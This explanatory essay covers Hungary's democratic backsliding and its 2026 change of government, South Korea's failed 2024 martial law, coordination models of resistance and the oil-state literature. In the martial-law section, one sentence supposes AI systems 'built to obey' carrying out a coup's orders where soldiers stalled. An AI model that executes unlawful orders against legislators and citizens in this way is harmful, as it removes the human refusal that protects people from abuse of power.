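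The governing majority also drew the constituencies. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, criticises parliament for redrawing more than a third of the boundaries in 2024 without an independent body. Budapest, where Fidesz was weak, lost two of its 18 seats, and the surrounding county gained two. Some change was necessary because the population had moved, but 20 constituencies still differed from the average number of voters by more than 10%, one of them by 22%. A vote in a constituency 22% larger than average carries about 18% less weight.

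Hungarians abroad voted under two sets of rules. Those without an address in Hungary, many of them from Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries who had gained citizenship under Orbán, could vote by post, but only for a party list. In 2014 about 95% of those who voted this way chose Fidesz. Emigrants who had kept a Hungarian address could vote for both a list and a constituency candidate, but they had to travel to an embassy or consulate.

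All of these rules work at the aggregation stage, and none requires falsifying ballots. Disproportionate results are also common in established democracies. In the United Kingdom, Labour won 63% of the seats in 2024 with 34% of the votes, but the next majority, however small, can repeal anything Labour passes. In Hungary, the bonus seats let Fidesz pass laws that an ordinary majority could not undo.

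### Judges and officials with long terms

A constitutional court can block a government that breaks the rules, and Fidesz began changing Hungary's court within months of taking office in 2010. An amendment that year let the governing majority nominate and elect judges alone, whereas the opposition had previously shared in nominating them. When the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay that autumn, parliament removed most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws and passed the tax again. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and by 2013 most of the judges had been chosen by Fidesz alone.

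The government lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 senior judges. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in November 2012, but by then others had taken many of the judges' posts. After András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, criticised the judicial reforms, a clause in the rules that accompanied the new constitution ended his term more than three years early. The European Court of Human Rights later found that this had violated his rights.

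Parliament also gave new office-holders terms that outlasted governments, such as nine years for the head of the office that administers the courts and 12 for constitutional judges. Long terms can protect officials from political pressure, but they can also let a party that fills every post at once keep influence after it loses. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, applies this point to the National Election Commission. A two-thirds majority elected seven of its members for nine years, so their terms run until 2031 unless parliament changes the law. The commission settles campaign disputes, and according to ODIHR, it refused on technical grounds to consider half of the cases it received before the 2026 vote.

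### What people heard, and what they dared to say

Fidesz gained control of most news media largely through money. The government was the country's biggest advertiser and placed most of its advertising with friendly outlets, so a critical newspaper risked losing its largest customer. Ádám Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs found in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021) that state advertising favoured outlets whose owners had ties to Fidesz, and that these outlets covered the government's corruption scandals less. Businessmen close to the party bought newspapers, radio stations and websites. In 2018 they donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review.

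By 2026 pro-government companies accounted for more than 80% of traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint report by several Hungarian civil groups. ODIHR's observers timed the news on the public channel M1 during the campaign. The government received about 43% of the airtime and Fidesz another 22%, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza, the main opposition party, received 29%, most of it negative.

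Persuasion tends to fade, but a government that dominates television can repeat its message every evening. In much of the countryside, few people heard that message disputed. But independent websites and the commercial channel RTL remained available, so Fidesz had a large advantage in shaping public opinion, not a monopoly.

People could criticise the government openly, but they sometimes suffered for it. In 2023 parliament set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence. It could not impose fines, but it publicly accused journalists and civil groups of serving foreign interests. In poor areas, ODIHR heard credible reports of pressure on voters who depended on public work schemes or social services. A 2025 law gave police grounds to ban Pride marches. More than 100,000 people defied the ban in Budapest that June, and the march showed each of them how many others were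 willing to do so.

### Why voters put up with it

Orbán's voters could have stopped him in 2014, 2018 or 2022. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik studied why voters might let such chances pass. They showed 1,691 American voters pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature and asked which they would choose. Each profile gave details such as the candidate's age, sex, race, profession, party and views on economic and social policy. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as that the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party, or that areas supporting the other party should have fewer polling stations. They varied these details at random to separate the effect of an undemocratic position from everything else about a candidate.

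Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by about 12 percentage points on average. A loss that large would decide many elections, but the average includes contests between candidates from the same party, where voters can punish one without helping the other side. Far fewer people punished a candidate when it meant giving up their own party and its policies. Graham and Svolik estimate that in realistic contests only about 3.5% of voters put democratic principles first. If that many switch, a candidate who was leading by 55% to 45% still wins by 51.5% to 48.5%.

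People might be stricter, or more forgiving, in a real election than in a survey. Graham and Svolik studied one real case, a 2017 congressional election in Montana. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, attacked a reporter the evening before polling day, when many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared early votes with those cast on the day and found that he lost support in politically moderate precincts but not in strongly partisan ones.

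Hungarian voters faced a harder choice than the Americans in the survey. In 2022 the opposition was an alliance of six parties, ranging from Socialists and Greens to Jobbik. To vote for it, a conservative who disliked Fidesz's changes to the courts had to accept a left-wing, or at least unpredictable, government. The survey also stated each candidate's undemocratic position plainly, while many Hungarians heard about the court changes from media that supported them, if they heard about them at all. Graham and Svolik's estimate is for the United States, but the reasoning behind it applies to any country where voters dislike the other side more than they dislike rule-breaking.

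### April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a party that had not stood in the previous parliamentary election, defeated Fidesz with 53.2% of the list vote to 38.6%. Turnout was 79.6%, the highest since the end of communism. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, a conservative who had spent years in Fidesz circles, became prime minister in May.

Hispán attributes the shift to high inflation, a stagnant economy, poor public services and the clemency scandal of 2024, in which the president pardoned a man who had helped cover up child abuse. This fits Graham and Svolik's findings fairly well. The damage to the courts had been public knowledge for more than a decade without bringing the government down. Voters left the governing party when their living standards fell and conservatives had a new party they could support without giving up their other views.

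The opposition also stopped splitting its votes. Several small parties withdrew in Tisza's favour, and only five national lists stood, the fewest since 1990. Magyar toured the country and used social media to reach voters without relying on television. The major platforms had stopped accepting political advertising, so Fidesz could no longer pay to reach more people there. Political Capital reports that Fidesz politicians posted twice as much as Tisza's candidates, but Tisza's posts reached two to three times as many people.

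Political Capital argues that Orbán's system depended on continually showing that a majority supported it, and that it collapsed once people could no longer overlook the discontent. Kuran's theory of hidden opinions would predict something similar. But independent polls had shown Tisza ahead for more than a year, so the election result surprised far fewer people than the revolutions of 1989 did.

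Voting and counting still worked. ODIHR and its partners rated voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they observed, and found almost every count they watched transparent. Fidesz had made it much harder for the opposition to win, but had not secured a way to stay in office if it clearly lost.

### Using the old tools to undo the old system

The electoral rules that Fidesz wrote for itself gave Tisza extra seats. In proportion to its votes, Tisza would have had about 106 seats, enough to govern but 27 short of a two-thirds majority. Cardinal laws would then have blocked much of its programme, and Fidesz's appointees would have stayed in place. Tisza instead won 141 seats, so it could amend the constitution without any other party.

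Parliament first limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which bars Orbán from returning. It closed the Sovereignty Protection Office at the same time, according to Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier*. The government also suspended the news service of public television and radio. On 13 July parliament passed the much broader seventeenth amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to KIRO 7's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

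Several parts of the amendment limit the new government as well as the old one. The Constitutional Court regained its full power to review tax and budget laws, and its judges can again elect their own president. Judges have more say in choosing the heads of the judiciary. Taxation, public finances and state property no longer require cardinal laws, so a future government with a small majority can change what Tisza does in these areas.

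Other parts of the amendment remove particular people. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 and who could have delayed new laws by sending them to the Constitutional Court. A retirement age of 70 removed four of the court's 15 judges, including its president, Péter Polt. A 12-year limit for members of parliament, which counts past service, will prevent 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again, by Gizińska's count. The limit affects nobody in Tisza's group because the party is new to parliament, according to *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), an article in the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet.

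Sulyok signed the amendment and left office on 19 July. In August parliament elected András Baka, the judge whose term Fidesz had cut short, to replace him, according to DW (2026). Baka had defended the amendment. In Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*, he says that a state under the rule of law could not use such measures, but that Orbán had turned Hungary into a captured state, in which officials like Sulyok were meant to keep the old system alive after an election defeat.

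The constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski also defends Sulyok's removal in *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She points out that Tisza had promised it in its manifesto, that the clause is openly aimed at one office rather than disguised as a general rule, and that the next president will serve only until a new constitution takes effect, or for five years at most. She doubts that Sulyok was defending constitutional principle rather than his job, because he had signed Fidesz's restrictive 2025 amendment without objection.

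Human Rights Watch and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had both criticised Orbán for years, support the aim but object to the method. They argue that a majority that can end one official's term by amendment can end any official's term. The government also allowed only five days for public comment on the draft amendment, although the law on consultation requires at least eight for ordinary bills, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026).

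Both sides have a case. About 70% of Hungarians wanted Sulyok to go, and Tisza had told voters what it would do. But Fidesz could also claim an electoral mandate in 2011, and a fixed term gives little protection if it depends on the official's popularity. Unlike Fidesz, Tisza has so far given some powers back to the courts and to future majorities. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sent a delegation to Budapest in October. Magyar Nemzet expected the commission's non-binding opinion in December, about five months after Sulyok left.

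By mid-November parliament had not changed the electoral system that produced its own supermajority. In July a senior Tisza politician had promised a system in which no party would be likely to win two-thirds of the seats, according to Noviny.sk's *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026). Sereg (2026) reports in *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit* that by November Magyar was promising reform only after the adoption of a new constitution, in one and a half to two years, and did not want to rule out two-thirds majorities altogether. The Fundamental Law of 2011, though heavily amended, also remains in force. The wait may be reasonable, since a new constitution will affect the electoral law, but it also lets the party that gains most from the present rules decide when to give them up.

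### How to measure a decline

Hungary is a standard example in the debate over whether democracy is declining worldwide. The best-known evidence for a decline comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. It asks several thousand experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions, such as how free the press is or whether the government respects court rulings. Usually about five experts answer each question for a country, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strictly they rate. V-Dem's 2023 report concluded that the average person in the world had only as much democracy in 2022 as in 1986. This average weights countries by population, so India counts for about a sixth of it and Hungary for almost nothing.

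Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this picture in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected indicators that depend less on judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, by what margins they win, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments imprison. On average, these showed little or no worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read so much about backsliding. They accept that some countries have declined and that rulers may have found subtler methods. But they argue that if those methods worked widely, ruling parties ought to be losing less often, and on average they were not.

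Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues from V-Dem replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that easily counted facts miss much of what makes an election democratic, and that choosing and coding those facts also takes judgement. They looked for signs that their experts had become harsher over time and found little evidence that this could explain the decline.

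Before 2026, election results alone would have been a poor guide to how democratic Hungary was. Fidesz won four elections in a row, but the Christian Social Union has led every government in Bavaria since 1957, and Bavaria is generally considered democratic. V-Dem's experts also considered the media, the courts and the electoral rules, and its 2020 report reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections without fair conditions. The 2026 result supports Little and Meng on a different point, that elections remained a real threat to the government, though the word "autocracy" might suggest otherwise.

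The expert ratings and the election record measure different things, and a country can count votes honestly after an unfair campaign. Researchers could close part of the gap between the two by counting more of what experts now have to judge. ODIHR's observers did this when they timed the news on M1. In other countries, researchers could similarly measure the distribution of state advertising, the number of voters in each constituency and the share of judges appointed by one party alone.

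## South Korea, December 2024: how a declaration of martial law was stopped

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television without warning. Martial law puts the army in charge of civilian government. The National Assembly voted to end it less than three hours later. Yoon tried to suspend political activity in one evening, in full public view, whereas Fidesz weakened Hungary's institutions over years, mostly through laws that few people read.

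Yoon, a conservative former prosecutor, had won the presidency narrowly in 2022. In April 2024 his liberal opponents and their allies won 192 of the Assembly's 300 seats. They cut his budget, impeached officials and pressed for an investigation of his wife, while he vetoed their bills. In his address he called them "anti-state forces" who sympathised with North Korea. He later claimed he had only wanted to alert the public to the deadlock, but the Constitutional Court rejected that defence.

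### The night of 3 December

Yoon declared martial law at 10:23 p.m., according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. By 10:40 the Democratic Party, the main opposition, had called an emergency session, and its leader, Lee Jae-myung, was urging all lawmakers to come to the Assembly. Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party, joined the call to annul the declaration. Martial law took effect at 11. The commander's first order banned all political activity, including sessions of the Assembly, and put the press under military control.

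Lee livestreamed his drive to the Assembly for nearly 23 minutes. *A timeline of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024) quotes him asking people to come and protect the lawmakers because the army might arrest them. The video ends with him climbing the fence. Police let lawmakers in for about half an hour, then closed the gates to everyone, so latecomers climbed over too, including the 67-year-old Speaker, Woo Won-shik.

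Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and later broke windows to get into the main building. Inside, lawmakers' aides piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Thousands of people had gathered at the gates, and one woman lay down in the road to stop an army vehicle.

Some members shouted at Woo to hold the vote at once, but he waited until the motion was formally ready, so that nobody could later call the vote void. At 1:03 a.m., all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The soldiers soon began to leave. Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos* puts Yoon's next television address at 4:29 a.m., almost three and a half hours after the vote. He said he would accept the Assembly's demand, and his cabinet quickly approved it.

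### Removal and trial

Impeaching a president takes 200 votes in the Assembly, eight more than the opposition had. On 7 December most of Yoon's party walked out, only 195 members voted, and Woo declared the motion invalid. Large crowds protested all week. On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, according to Michigan Public's *South Korea's parliament votes to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2024). At least 12 members of his party must therefore have voted to impeach him. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025, and Lee won the presidential election that June.

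The criminal cases are still going on. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that in July 2026 the court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation and using his security guards to resist arrest. In February, a court had sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. An appeals court will rule on that sentence on 26 January 2027, according to Anews' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

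The case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, raises the question of how much an official must do to stop an unlawful order. The trial court sentenced him to 23 years, partly because it held that the government's second-in-command had a duty to prevent martial law. The appeals court rejected part of this reasoning and reduced the sentence to 15 years. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court voted nine to three to send the case back, finding no proof that Han had convened ministers to help Yoon. It did not overturn the finding that he had discussed cutting off power and water to critical media outlets. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Democratic Party, now in government, accused the chief justice of "judicial insurrection" and that some of its leaders threatened to impeach him.

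### A rule, a crowd and reluctant soldiers

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members ask him to, as Reuters explains in *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. Yoon's opponents therefore needed 151 members to meet and vote. They did not have to persuade a judge or a general, or prove that there was no emergency. But the rule depended on the members being able to meet. In May 1980, when a similar rule was in force, troops sealed off the Assembly building before members could hold a planned discussion on lifting martial law.

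The constitution also required the cabinet to review the declaration beforehand, but this check failed. Yoon summoned 11 members, and several of them testified that he only informed them of his decision. The Supreme Court's majority called the meeting little more than a formality, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. A president can dismiss his ministers, a power he doesn't have over members of the Assembly.

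The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to the half-hearted way soldiers and police did their jobs. An operations officer in Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for some 40 minutes by refusing them clearance to cross restricted airspace. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his superior told him to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he ordered the troops following him to stop short of a bridge on the way. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag people out. Yoon denied that he had meant lawmakers. Two officers below Kwak testified that the order reached them, but the troops never entered the chamber where members were voting. Officers and soldiers could obstruct the plan because it needed their cooperation, and it would not have needed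 that cooperation if AI systems built to obey had been doing their work.

The army never took over the television stations or cut the mobile network, so live broadcasts could show people where to go and made it harder for soldiers to use force unseen. People understood what they saw through their memory of earlier martial law. CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* notes that this was the first martial law since 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan was taking power and his troops killed protesters in Gwangju. A film about Chun's coup had sold some 13 million tickets the year before Yoon's declaration, in a country of about 51 million people. Officers also knew that a court had convicted Chun in the 1990s, even though his coup had succeeded.

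We can't tell from one night how much each of these causes contributed, because they were all present together. The comparison with 1980 shows that the rule was not enough on its own. It probably still mattered a great deal, because it gave the crowd something specific to protect and the soldiers a lawful reason to go home.

### When it pays to resist

Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), argued that constitutional limits on a ruler hold only if the ruler has an interest in respecting them, which depends on whether citizens can act together. In his model, a ruler may violate the rights of two groups of citizens, and each group then decides whether to resist without knowing the other's choice. The ruler falls if both resist, but can defeat either group alone.

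These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Each group begins with 10. A successful violation takes 4 from each group, and a group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance succeeds. The first number in each cell is Group A's result and the second is Group B's.

| | Group B resists | Group B stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A resists** | 9, 9 | 5, 6 |
| **Group A stays at home** | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |

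If Group A expects B to resist, it should resist too, because it gets 9 instead of 6. If it expects B to stay at home, it should also stay at home, because it gets 6 instead of 5. Both outcomes are stable, so both groups may end up with 6 even though each would have resisted if it had expected the other to. A ruler who expects them to resist together will not try.

Each group's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Group A does better by resisting if it thinks the chance that B will join is above 25%. If soldiers might shoot, raising the harm from resisting from 1 to 3, A would need to think the chance is above 75%. In this example, the required chance is the harm from resisting divided by the 4 that the ruler would take.

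A clear limit can make that confidence reasonable. Roger Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution people choose because they expect everyone else to notice it too. If a constitution forbids something specific and the ruler does it in public, both groups can treat the breach as the signal to resist without meeting beforehand. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends this to law in general, arguing that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a standard of what counts as wrong.

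It also has to be common knowledge that someone has crossed the limit. If a thousand people each receive a private message about troops at the Assembly, none of them can be sure that the others know. A live broadcast removes that doubt, since every viewer knows that millions are watching the same pictures. Besides informing people, Lee's livestream let those deciding whether to go out see that others were already on their way.

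Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, object that models like this leave out a step, because people must first agree that an event is a breach. A president who declares martial law will say that the emergency is real. South Korea's rule avoids much of this difficulty because it lets a vote of the legislature settle the matter. People who disagreed about the threat from North Korea could still agree that the 190 votes to lift martial law exceeded the 151 required.

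### Buying off one group

The ruler can do better by taking from one group and sharing with the other than by attacking everyone. In the same example, suppose he takes 4 from Group A and gives 1 of it to Group B. Group B now has 11 if it stays at home and 9 if it joins a successful resistance, so it stays at home, and Group A can't win alone. Weingast considered this asymmetry hard for citizens to overcome.

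Group B may still help if it fears that it will be next. It gives up 2 by resisting now, but if that secures an alliance strong enough to deter the ruler in future, it avoids a possible loss of 4. Helping is then worthwhile if B thinks the ruler would more likely than not turn on it otherwise. People who trust the ruler, or dislike the other group enough, will not find helping worthwhile.

Yoon attacked his own party as well as the opposition, when he might have attacked only the opposition. He banned all political activity, and the list of people to be arrested included Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party. Conservatives in the Assembly therefore had their own reason to vote against martial law. A few days later, most of them walked out of the vote to impeach Yoon, which could have removed a conservative president and probably put Lee in office. The protests and the prospect of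 defending Yoon at the next election may have changed some minds before the second vote, but 85 members still voted against impeachment.

### Soldiers watch each other too

Soldiers in a coup face a similar problem. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that most officers care above all about ending up on the same side as the rest of the army, because they want to avoid fighting their comrades and could lose their careers or lives if they pick the losing side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is for someone on the ground to tell whether a coup is succeeding. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain, classically by seizing the radio station and announcing that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they side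 with the plotters and the coup succeeds.

An invented example shows how quickly such beliefs can change behaviour. Suppose a colonel who obeys gains 2 if martial law holds but loses 10 if it collapses, because he goes on trial. If he stalls, he loses 4 if it holds and nothing if it collapses. Obeying is his better choice only if he thinks martial law has more than about a 63% chance of holding. A colonel who put that chance at 70% at 11 p.m. might well have put it at 30% after watching the vote on his phone, which would make stalling the better choice.

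Another advantage of stalling is that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary military slowness. An officer who waits for flight clearance can tell whichever side wins that he was following procedure.

Singh found a strong correlation between projecting control and success, though some of the causation may run the other way, since a stronger faction can also capture a radio station more easily. Coups led from the top of the armed forces usually have the best chance, and Yoon had the defence minister and several senior generals on his side. Singh's theory explains why he still failed. The planners kept their circle small to preserve secrecy, so many of the officers they needed learned of the operation only that evening. By then the opposition was being widely broadcast, and citizens and soldiers learned simultaneously from the Assembly's vote that martial law was failing.

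### How close it came

If soldiers or police had kept out 40 of the 190 lawmakers, the remaining 150 would have been one short of a majority. The helicopters' delay and the half-hour in which lawmakers could use the gates may each have made a difference of that many votes. Soldiers cut the power to part of the building a few minutes after the vote, and could have disrupted it if they had acted a little earlier. Yoon had also chosen a Tuesday during the Assembly's regular session, when many members were in Seoul. On a holiday weekend, far more would have been in their constituencies.

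Accidents matter more in a coordination problem than in an election, because early movers influence everyone who is still waiting. One shot fired into the crowd at midnight might have driven people off the street or brought more onto it. But some of what looks like luck had causes. The airspace officer refused to clear the flights because he did not know their purpose, which is what a well-run army would want from him. Voters had given the opposition enough seats to win the vote without anyone from Yoon's party. A future president could still learn from Yoon's mistakes, close the gates before speaking and shut down the mobile network.

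### Emergency powers that expire

Under South Korea's rule, martial law continues until the Assembly acts, so a president can prolong it by preventing the Assembly from meeting. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposed the opposite default, in which emergency powers end unless the legislature votes to extend them. He was writing about terrorist attacks on the United States. He accepted that governments need extra powers for a short time to prevent a second strike and calm the public, but he worried that politicians would use the panic to make those powers permanent.

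Ackerman summarised his "supermajoritarian escalator" in The American Prospect. The president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless a majority in both houses of Congress extended them for two months. The next two-month extension would require 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman said he was not committed to the exact figures. In a chamber of 300 where everyone votes, the thresholds would be 151, 180, 210 and 240 votes. A governing party with two-thirds of the seats, as Fidesz had, could keep emergency powers for about four and a half months before it needed votes from outside the party.

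Blocking the legislature would be pointless under this scheme, because the president would need its vote to extend the emergency. Yoon's party had 108 seats, so he could not have won even the first extension. But he would have had a week or two before that vote, and his plan would have taken only hours. A community could combine the two rules, so that a majority could end an emergency at any time and the emergency would lapse without a vote to extend it.

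David Cole replied in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that the escalator might well end emergencies on time, but that it left open the harder question of which powers a government should have during them. South Korea's martial law commander could take special measures on arrests, searches, the press and public meetings, and had authority over all administrative and judicial matters. If he had used these powers to detain the leaders of both parties, an expiry date two months away would have done little to protect them.

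The constitution does not let the president restrict the legislature, so the Constitutional Court held that the ban on the Assembly's activities was unlawful. In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from its grounds unless the Speaker asks for them, and to punish anyone who obstructs members entering. Much of what happened in 2024 was already illegal, so the amendment's main use may be to give officers sent to the Assembly in the future a clearer reason to refuse their orders.

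## Oil states: what happens when rulers need little from their citizens

Yoon's plan failed partly because he depended on officers and soldiers, and they were slow to obey. When rulers need work, taxes, votes or obedience from ordinary people, those people have leverage because they can refuse. A state that sells oil can pay its army and officials without taxing its people heavily, and it needs only a small workforce to extract the oil. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether this makes oil states less democratic. More recently, several writers on AI have used these states as a model of what automation could do to citizens elsewhere.

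### How oil might weaken citizens

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on payments from abroad, usually for a natural resource. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) sorts the explanations for these countries' politics into three groups.

He calls the first the rentier effect. Kings in early modern England and France had to bargain with the people they taxed, and many historians trace the demand for representation to those bargains. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low and avoid the bargain. He can also hand out jobs and favours, and keep businesses and associations dependent on the state so that they don't organise against it. The second is the repression effect, in which oil pays for larger security forces. The third is the modernisation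 effect, in which oil can make a country rich without creating the educated, specialised workforce that has bargaining power elsewhere.

Not every specialist accepts the link between taxes and representation. John Waterbury, who studied the Middle East, found that heavy taxation there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not demands for democracy.

### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

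Ross tested the claim with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and measured the country's oil reliance as fuel exports divided by GDP. He estimated how oil reliance was related to the score five years later, after allowing for the earlier score, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and worldwide trends.

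Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP in the mid-1990s, and Ross estimated that this level of reliance lowers a country's score on a democracy scale by 1.5 points. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This difference fits the argument that citizens have more leverage when rulers need their money or work, because farming employs many people and its income usually reaches private hands before the state gets any of it.

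The same oil field does more damage in a poor country. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. If income per person was $800 before the discovery, oil makes up well over a third of the enlarged economy, and the country loses 0.93 points. If income was $8,000, oil makes up about 6% of the economy, and the loss is 0.16 points.

Ross also ran a rough check of the explanations. When he added a measure of how much revenue came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. So low taxes may explain about a sixth of that effect, and most of it remains unexplained.

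### Comparing each country with its own past

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a comparison between countries can mistake one of those differences for an effect of oil. Researchers can reduce this problem with a fixed-effects model, which compares each country only with itself over time and so removes differences that stay constant, such as location or colonial past. Ross had tried one, and he reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant.

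Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended this approach with data going back to 1800. They tested whether each of 53 countries that relied on natural resources became less democratic as its resource income grew. Eight did, 19 became more democratic, and the results for the other 26 were inconclusive. They also found no sign in their statistical models that oil harmed democracy.

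Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, answered with the same data. They noted that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, there was little reason to expect an effect before the 1970s.

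| Period | Yearly chance of a transition to democracy, countries with little or no oil | The same, countries producing over $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Over 22 years, a 3.70% yearly chance of a transition gives a 56% chance of at least one, while a 1.56% yearly chance gives 29%.

Andersen and Ross also objected that much of Haber and Menaldo's earlier study compared oil states only with their own past. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but they fell behind other countries, which changed much faster. The earlier study also included some comparisons with neighbouring countries. When Andersen and Ross repeated these and allowed the effect of oil to change in 1980, the later effect was negative in all four tests and statistically significant in three.

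Their estimates are not very stable, though. In one model that assumes the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. Assuming the change came in 1984, the loss is 4.7 points. They also say the data on nationalisation are too poor to prove that it was the cause. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used additional measures of democracy and other statistical methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income.

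There is fairly good evidence that oil-rich dictatorships largely missed the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but weaker evidence about why. Oil seems to have less effect on countries that are already democratic. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil helped dictatorships survive but had no average effect on democracies.

### Norway's head start

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable and mostly honest officials, working courts and an inquisitive press. Because these institutions existed before the oil money, ministers who wanted to spend it on their friends would have had to get past parliament, the newspapers and the next election.

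Norway put much of its oil money into a public fund that invests it for the future. In 2025 the fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway also fits the findings of a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

But the Norwegian state has always depended on its people. Oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and the rest comes largely from taxes on people's work, spending and businesses. Norwegians therefore had leverage over the state as well as strong institutions, and we can't tell from Norway's history whether the institutions would have survived without that leverage.

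### If machines replaced the taxpayers

Drago and Laine argue that AI could make most governments less dependent on their citizens, as oil did in some countries. A modern state builds schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive people pay more tax. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, educating people no longer brings in revenue. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have less reason to pay for them. Its money would come from AI companies and from the owners of things AI needs, such as land and energy.

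They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022. If that share rose towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75%, that would be a sign that governments were depending less on their people.

Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be worse than the curse of oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries. An oil state also needs people to staff its ministries and army, but AI systems might take over that work as well.

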